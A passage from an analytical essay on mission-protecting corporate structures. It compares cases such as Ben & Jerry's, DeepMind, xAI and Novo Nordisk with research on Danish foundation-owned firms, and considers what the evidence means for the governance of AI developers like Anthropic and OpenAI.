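Timing explains much of the difference between DeepMind and Ben & Jerry's, which obtained its independent board while Unilever was still trying to buy the company. DeepMind's founders asked for a binding structure after they had sold theirs to Google, when their only remaining leverage was their future work. One of them, Mustafa Suleyman, later co-founded Inflection, the PBC that lost most of its staff to Microsoft.

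Elon Musk's xAI shows that a company can drop a mission protection with little public notice when no one is responsible for guarding it. xAI registered in Nevada in 2023 as a public benefit corporation. CNBC reported in August 2025, citing state records, that xAI had given up that status by May 9, 2024. More than a year passed before the change attracted public attention. When xAI gave up the status, Musk was already suing OpenAI, accusing it of abandoning its mission. xAI has since become part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company.

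Musk controlled xAI, so dropping its status as a public benefit corporation (PBC) may have changed little about how it behaved. The case is weak evidence that PBC status protects nothing, because no known decision would have been different under it. It is better evidence that secrecy can keep outsiders from objecting to the loss of a protection, since they must first hear about it and nobody at xAI had the job of telling them.

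### Studies of foundation-owned companies

Denmark offers a much larger sample, since foundations there control hundreds of companies, including the brewer Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. A founder typically gives the foundation enough voting shares to control the company, and the foundation's board chooses its own successors or appoints them under rules in its charter. Denmark has a special law for such foundations, and a state authority supervises them.

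Economists might expect foundation-owned companies to do badly, because a foundation has no owners who profit when it supervises the company well, and nobody can buy the company to replace poor managers. Steen Thomsen, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, has spent decades testing this prediction with co-authors.

*Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Thomsen and Rose, 2004) compared foundation-owned companies on the Copenhagen stock exchange with other listed companies and found that the foundation-owned companies performed no worse. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared the behavior and profits of foundation-owned companies with those of other Danish companies. The foundation-owned companies changed owners and managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer.

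*The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2021) compared more than 100 foundation-owned companies with one another, using data from 2003 to 2008. Companies tended to perform better when the foundation kept its distance from their managers, for example by having different people on the two boards. By that standard, Anthropic's trustees, who do not sit on its board, are better placed than OpenAI's Foundation, which shares nearly all its directors with the company. But distance may be partly a result of success, since a large and profitable company can more easily afford two separate boards.

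At Novo Nordisk, the guardian won a dispute with the board. In October 2025, when the company was losing ground in the market for obesity drugs, its controlling foundation demanded wider changes to the board than the directors would accept. The chair and six other directors left, and the foundation's own chair took over. The foundation had most of the votes, and investors had no reason to fear that it would sacrifice profit, since it wanted the company to compete harder.

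### Selection effects and the need for capital

Founders usually give a company to a foundation only after it has succeeded, by which time the weakest companies have already disappeared. Foundation-owned companies are therefore not a random sample. Suppose 1,000 companies start in the same year, 300 are left after 20 years, and 150 are left after 40. Founders give some of the 20-year-old companies to foundations, which have no effect on their survival. Half of those companies will last another 20 years, while only 15% of the original 1,000 will reach the age of 40. Comparing these two rates would make it look as if the foundations had more than tripled the chance of survival.

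Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing companies of the same age, size and industry, but they cannot easily measure the founder's judgment. If founders give their best companies to foundations and sell the rest, foundation-owned companies will do better even when the foundations add nothing. The comparison could also understate the foundations' effect if founders turn to them because they have no capable heir. Comparing foundation-owned companies with one another, as Hansmann and Thomsen did, avoids some of these difficulties but does not show how the same companies would have done with ordinary owners.

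Even a perfect study of Danish companies might have little relevance to an AI developer. Many of them grew steadily out of their own profits, which suits a foundation because it can lose control when the company sells shares. Suppose a foundation owns 60% of a company worth $10 billion, and every share carries one vote. If the company sells $5 billion of new shares to investors, the foundation's stake falls to 40% and it loses its majority. A brewer can avoid this by expanding more slowly, but an AI developer that did the same might fall behind its competitors within a year.

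Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's Foundation avoid this problem because they hold special voting shares, but both companies still need investors to pay for new data centers. A company that borrows little and funds itself from profits rarely has to ask investors for money. Low debt may therefore help explain why the guardians of Danish foundation-owned companies last, but AI developers are unlikely to share that advantage.

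### Where the cases and the statistics agree and clash

Both the cases and the statistics show that a guardian has less difficulty when its mission and profit are aligned. Fried and Reiter observe that Novo Nordisk's foundation needs the company's dividends to pay for medical research, as the Hershey trust needs them for its school. Most of the evidence for successful foundation ownership comes from guardians of this sort. The guardians of Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI tried to impose decisions that could cost investors heavily, and both were defeated.

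The evidence seems to conflict on whether such arrangements last. The Danish companies outlive their competitors, while the best-known guardians with costly missions have lost their disputes. This is partly because researchers count every quiet year at a Danish company, but a guardian with a radical mission becomes famous when something goes wrong. Fried and Reiter also leave out companies such as Bosch and Patagonia, which are controlled by mission entities but have no outside investors to fight with. That exclusion is part of the reason their sample is only three.

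The larger problem is that survival studies measure whether a company lasts, not whether its guardian keeps or uses its powers. Ben & Jerry's, which is growing rapidly and has sales of more than $1 billion a year, would count as a survivor in such a study, although none of the independent directors who fought for its mission remains on the board. DeepMind would also count as a survivor.

The evidence conflicts on how close a guardian should be to the company. Hansmann and Thomsen's results support keeping a distance. But OpenAI's independent directors misjudged employees they did not know well, and Ben & Jerry's directors relied on managers who answered to Unilever. Distance probably helps a foundation judge managers by their commercial results, which it can read in the accounts. A guardian that wants the company to give up profit also needs people inside who will carry out the decision.
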